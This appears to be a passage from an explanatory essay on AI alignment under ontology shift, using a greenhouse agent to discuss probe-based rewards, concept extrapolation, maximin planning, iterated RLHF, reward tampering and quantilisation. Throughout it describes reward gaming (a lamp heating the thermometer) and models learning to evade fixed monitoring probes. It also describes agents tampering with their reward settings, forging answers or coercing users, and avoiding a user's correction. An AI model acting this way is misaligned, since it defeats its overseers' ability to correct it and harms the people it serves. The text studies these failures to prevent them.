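The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less, 35 from the influence of inserted corrections on the text that followed, and 13 from repairs to individual claims. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model's hallucinations fell by about 31%, so the reward explains only part of the improvement. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer versus 63.6), so it hadn't simply become less informative.

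After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model, and the probes chose successful corrections about as well as they had on the frozen copy. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an article about the study, calls this encouraging but "only a first data point". The reward had never depended on the trained model's activations, so the result shows that the features survived 360 steps of training without showing whether they would survive if training pushed them to change.

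The frozen copy and its probes are also still a proxy, because they form a learned reward model. A model in training might find text that scores well without being accurate, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change their result. A frozen copy also keeps its old ontology. If the grower froze the first greenhouse model, with its single "temperature", a description of a warm thermometer would count as a warm greenhouse, and the lamp would earn the reward again.

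The alternative is to probe the model being trained and keep updating the probe, because a model trained against a fixed probe can learn to evade it without behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refitted its probes as the network changed. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. In another experiment, on harmful requests, the models became less harmful but often produced garbled or irrelevant text, because the probe's score didn't specify what a good answer would be.

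Other attempts have failed. For their student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found a probe that identified correct solutions almost perfectly. When they made the probe part of the reward, the model's performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used features inside a robot's control network that were associated with success. Choosing the actions with the best feature scores gave much higher scores than choosing at random, but didn't make the robot succeed more often. The network wasn't trained further, so the features can't have drifted and must already have been a poor proxy for success.

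### Would a successful probe be a direct translator?

One argument for optimism is that most probes are too small to be ARC's human simulator, because a few thousand weights can't hold a person's model of the world. But a probe doesn't need to simulate a person if the network already does. Language models represent what various people think, and the probes that predicted Alice's opinion could easily read it from the network. In a greenhouse agent that knows nothing about people, a probe would more easily track the sensor temperature by mistake than a person's beliefs.

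Goodfire's result shows that a reward read from internal features can improve behaviour that would otherwise be expensive for people to check. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the larger model with web search. But that larger model produced both the labels and the judgements used to evaluate the result. So, as with ARC's two reporters, we can't tell from the result whether the probe detects true claims or claims the larger model would accept.

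A better test would include cases where the labeller is wrong and someone else knows the truth. Researchers would keep these cases out of training, then check whether the probe's output matched the labeller's answers or the facts. Roger and colleagues' cases of faked diamonds come close, since all the measurements support the wrong answer, and the mixed results are a reason for caution. Even a perfect score would not show whether the probe tracks the truth or the opinion of a better-informed observer. ARC found the same problem in its own proposals for better data.

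In the greenhouse example, the grower could place a separate thermometer among the plants and record its readings for a few days with the lamp on. A probe trained on this data would have to rely on the network's representation of the air temperature. But only a grower who already knew about the lamp would think to collect the data.

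## What designs could keep a goal attached when the model changes?

If the grower has never thought of the lamp, any protection has to come from how the agent forms its model, carries its goal over to a new model, or chooses its plans. Some designs are meant to preserve the goal's meaning when the model changes. Others are meant to limit the damage if the goal attaches to the wrong thing.

### Restricting the models an agent can form

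AIXI accepts any program that predicts its inputs, so nobody can find diamonds in its hypotheses. AIXI-atomic's hypotheses are so restricted that it can explain quantum physics only by supposing that a giant computer is simulating it. Yudkowsky suggested looking for something in between, a *transparent prior*, whose hypotheses would all be written in a language that people know how to search but that could still account for any observations a computer could generate.

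One candidate is a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayes net that repeats at every time step. These networks can represent any computer with limited memory. Because they are causal models, designers can search them for "whatever causes pictures of diamonds", which they can't do in an arbitrary program. They could also search by structure, such as for a thing with six parts of one kind that bonds to four things like itself. When the agent revised its model, the designers would repeat the same search.

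In the greenhouse agent's better model, a search for "the cause of the reading" could return either the air or the sensor, but a search for "the common cause of the reading and the plants' growth" returns only the air.

The method fails if the network that predicts best does so by simulating some other program, because the diamonds are then hidden inside the simulation. Christiano pointed out that an advanced agent might also conclude that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it. The agent would then treat whatever the simulator had chosen as the most likely cause of its pictures. A restricted language may also exclude the most accurate model or make it slower to run. Nobody can yet measure how much accuracy or speed would be lost, because nobody has a suitable language for describing the whole world.

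### Noticing when a concept comes apart

The researcher Stuart Armstrong defines *model splintering* as what happens when the features on which someone built a goal break down (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). When physicists gave up the ether, for example, they didn't have to discard every result based on it, but they did have to extend those results into a new framework. In *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), Franklin, Gorman and colleagues use the title term for the ability to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one.

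To do this, the greenhouse agent could keep a record of past days on which it knew whether it had earned the reward. When its "temperature" variable splits, it redescribes those days using the new variables for air and sensor. It then looks for simple rewards over the new variables that match the record, and finds that rewarding warm air and rewarding a warm sensor both do. It compares the two across every situation possible under its new model. They give different results in the lamp case, so the goal has splintered, and the agent should be cautious or ask for help. If the agent had learned only that air consists of molecules, the simple candidates would still have given the same results, and it could have carried on.

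The restriction to simple rewards matters because a reward for warm air on every day except next Tuesday also fits the record. Without some limit, every goal would count as splintered. In his formal account, Armstrong requires "natural" candidates but leaves much of what that means to judgement.

The agent also has to compare candidates with the original record, not with its latest version of the goal. Otherwise, if an earlier update had tied the goal to the sensor, the sensor would still look like the obvious continuation when a variable for the air appeared later. The agent would then notice no ambiguity.

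The main experimental test uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the training levels. When the researchers put it elsewhere, trained agents often missed it and ran to the end. Agents made this mistake less often when the coin was placed at random in more of the training levels, but designers can only do that if they know which two things to separate, in this case the coin and the end of the level.

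Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used an algorithm that needed no such knowledge. It examined recordings from 50 levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards, and produced two candidates, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The researchers then tested several agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
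|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Maximises the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The person only had to choose between two pictures, each showing success under one candidate goal. But the agent that used this choice also practised for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, which may explain some of its advantage over ordinary training. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the right two candidates. Moving a coin changes the agent's surroundings rather than the variables in its model, so the experiment tests whether an algorithm can find rival goals, but not whether an agent can tell that its ontology has shifted.

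Armstrong's group also built a test from photographs. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face had the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face had "SAD". An algorithm had to learn to classify both the expression and the word. It could also use unlabelled photographs. When the face and the word disagreed in 10% of these, the group's method reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with the 75% that mostly random behaviour could score.

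The general method is still a plan. It has three components: recognising when a new situation matters for people's values, working out which concepts apply to it, and extending the values correctly. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) lists solutions to all three among the things a small research team would have to produce.

### Choosing plans that suit every rebinding

An agent that can't tell which rebinding is right could keep all of them. Let $\Phi$ be the set of candidate maps from new states to old ones. A cautious agent chooses the plan whose worst score is highest:

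$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \mathbb{E}[\,U(\phi(s)) \mid \pi\,].$$

In the greenhouse, the goal could refer to the air or the sensor:

| Plan | If the goal means air | If the goal means sensor | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Heater | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heater and shutters | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lamp on thermometer | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

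The heater and shutters are the better choice both in the worst case and on average. This caution gives up little, because if the grower had really wanted a warm sensor, the lamp would have scored only 0.05 more.

The average is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how finely the model divides things. Suppose the agent has separate variables for the thermometer's bulb, casing, display and other parts, so that the lamp satisfies eight candidates and fails only one, the air. The lamp's average is then $(8 \times 1.00 + 0.60)/9$, or about 0.956, so the agent switches to the lamp, even though its worst case is still 0.60. A rule that accepts any plan that satisfies most candidates would fail in the same way.

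But a single absurd candidate can make the worst-case rule useless. If the set includes the temperature of the soil ten metres down, which is never in range, every plan has a worst case of zero and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Leaving out the right candidate is more dangerous. If the set contains the sensor reading and the air temperature near the roof, but not near the floor, the agent can satisfy every candidate while the seedlings freeze.

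### Asking people

Much of this caution is unnecessary if a person can choose between the candidates. For example, the agent might describe a cold greenhouse with a warm thermometer and ask the grower whether that counts as success.

An agent that asks only when it expects to gain may not ask often enough. Suppose it is 95% sure that the goal refers to the sensor. The lamp then has an expected score of 0.98. Asking first and then choosing the best plan for the answer would raise the expected score to 0.9975, a gain of at most 0.0175 once the time and effort of asking are counted. If that time and effort outweigh the gain, the agent will use the lamp without asking. Yet if the grower meant the air, using the lamp instead of the heater and shutters lowers the true result by 0.35. Designers might therefore require the agent to ask whenever different candidate goals have different best plans,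 however confident it is. This would protect the plants but interrupt the grower more often.

The agent must also find "people" in its new model, which is a deeper problem. If its instructions define its programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify whom to ask. Yudkowsky suggested that programmers might be relatively easy to identify as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist, but an intruder who changed the code would also be one of its causes.

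Designers could avoid the search by telling the agent to trust any input from a particular keyboard. Like a goal defined over thermometer readings, that definition would survive any ontology shift, but the agent could type the answer itself, just as it could tamper with a thermometer.

Even if the agent asks the right person, its incentives matter. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that wants to learn its user's preferences might interrogate the user by force. People may also have no answer to give. If their own concept has split into several, they may not have formed a preference among them, and more questions won't reveal one.

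### Refreshing the reward

Designers can keep revising the reward instead of waiting for questions. Many developers of language models do this in a repeated cycle. People compare the model's latest answers, the developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and then they train the language model on the new reward.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds using a language model with 410 million parameters and reward models that were mostly smaller. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round, as the reward models came closer to the judge's preferences. The improvement slowed after three rounds for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

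Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones, but each round required more training than the last. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable, though it discarded earlier progress. Continuing from the latest model often failed to undo over-optimisation from earlier rounds.

Between rounds, the reward model stays fixed while the language model learns to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In the greenhouse, if the grower reviews the agent once a month and the agent discovers the lamp the day after a review, the plants could be cold for weeks. More frequent reviews would reduce the damage but take more of the grower's time.

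Wolf and colleagues also used a judge whose preferences were correct by definition. A grower who sees only the temperature log would approve of the lamp at every review, so each refresh would reinforce the mistake. The method works best when people can recognise a bad result after it happens, even if they couldn't have predicted it.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

If people can revise a reward function, an agent may be able to revise it too. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent at time $k$ maximises the left-hand sum below, which it can raise by changing future settings. Everitt and colleagues analyse an older proposal to use the right-hand sum instead, which scores all future states with the present settings:

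$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k).$$

In one example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the function switches to rewarding diamonds. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by stepping on certain squares. The ordinary agent changes them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

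Agents that use the present reward function have no reason to do this, and there are two types. One takes into account that a different reward function would change its later actions. It avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. The other plans as if it will always follow its present reward function. It neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and it collects diamonds once the user corrects it.

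An agent that protects its reward function prevents accidental damage to it, but also resists the questions and refreshes that might repair a bad rebinding. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function accepts those repairs but won't prevent accidental damage. These results rest on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Neither version solves the rebinding problem. If the agent starts describing states with new variables, something still has to translate them for the current reward function. The change also doesn't stop the agent from using the lamp, because the lamp alters the reading that goes into the reward function without changing the function.

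Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that try to learn the reward the user intended. One version treats the user's corrections as evidence, but its designers must specify how the corrections relate to what the user wants. Another works out what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. Both may ignore a correction they consider uninformative, and both can need a lot of computation.

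### Optimising less

Designers can also prevent the agent from pushing any goal too far. Karwowski and colleagues turned their geometry of over-optimisation into a rule for stopping training early. It assumes that the designers know an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If $J(\pi_i)$ is the proxy reward of the $i$th policy in training, and $\eta_i$ is the point that represents it, training should stop as soon as

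$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow within the space of policies. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. Take a proxy of length 1 and a path along a wall that gains 0.34 per unit. If the true reward could be up to 40 degrees away, the threshold is 0.64 and training stops. If it is at most 10 degrees away, the threshold is 0.17 and training continues.

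If the gains per unit keep shrinking as training proceeds, this rule finds the policy on the path with the best worst case over all true rewards within the angle $\theta$. They also derive an objective for finding the best worst case among all policies. Let $\eta_\parallel$ be how far a policy's point lies in the proxy's direction, and $\eta_\perp$ how far it lies to the side. The agent should maximise

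$$\eta_\parallel - \tan(\theta)\, \eta_\perp.$$

In experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward that further training would have caused. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training when any possible true reward might fall, even if most would still rise.

An ontology shift can invalidate $\theta$. The angle is zero in the first greenhouse model, so the rule lets training continue to the end. When the temperature variable splits, the angle becomes greater than zero, and designers who keep the old limit may get as much over-optimisation as if they had no rule.

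Another method keeps the agent close to a policy that people already trust. Wolf and colleagues used the standard version for language models, in which the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the trusted model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is applied to plans, the best policy chooses each plan with a probability proportional to $\pi_0 e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose the trusted policy uses the lamp once in 1,000 days and the heater and shutters on the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent uses the lamp on about 0.2% of days. This rises to about 13% with $\beta = 0.01$ and about 96% with $\beta = 0.005$. The penalty therefore gives little protection if $\beta$ is too small, but a large $\beta$ also discourages plans that are better than the trusted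 ones.

*Quantilisation* puts a firm limit on this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea, which Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed for goals that leave out things people care about. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantiliser ranks the actions a trusted source would take and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of choosing the highest-scoring action. If the trusted source takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantiliser takes it with probability at most $D(a)/q$.

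Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what this guarantees. Suppose the proxy never understates the true value, and under the trusted source it overstates it by at most $k$ on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value}] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{proxy}] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose the grower's past behaviour was to do nothing on 20% of days, use the heater on 40%, use the heater and shutters on 39.9%, and leave a lamp on the thermometer on 0.1%. The proxy overstates the lamp's value by 0.40, so $k = 0.0004$. With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser uses the lamp on 1% of days and the heater and shutters on 99%. The air is then in range 94.65% of the time, exactly what the formula guarantees. Copying the grower would give 86.0%, and maximising the proxy would give 60%. But if $q$ is only 0.001, the top fraction contains only the lamp, so the quantiliser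 uses it every day.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but earned its reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimiser learned to fall over. Quantilisers did better than optimisers by the true measure in all three tasks. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than imitating the human demonstrations in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

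The guarantee does not hold if the proxy can both overstate and understate the true value without limit. It applies to whole plans, so if an agent quantilises ten decisions separately with $q = 0.1$, some sequences of decisions could become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the trusted source.

A quantiliser never takes an action its trusted source would never take, which is useful under ontology shift. If nobody had ever put a lamp on the thermometer, learning about sensors wouldn't lead the agent to do it. But the agent also can't use a new and better way to heat the greenhouse.

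Armstrong objects that quantilisers provide no way to set an agent's level of caution, and proposes basing it on splintering. An agent could optimise freely while its candidate rewards agree and become more conservative as they diverge, so it would lose performance mainly when its goal is ambiguous. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest that their stopping rule could show when training needs more information about the true reward, but they explored this only briefly.
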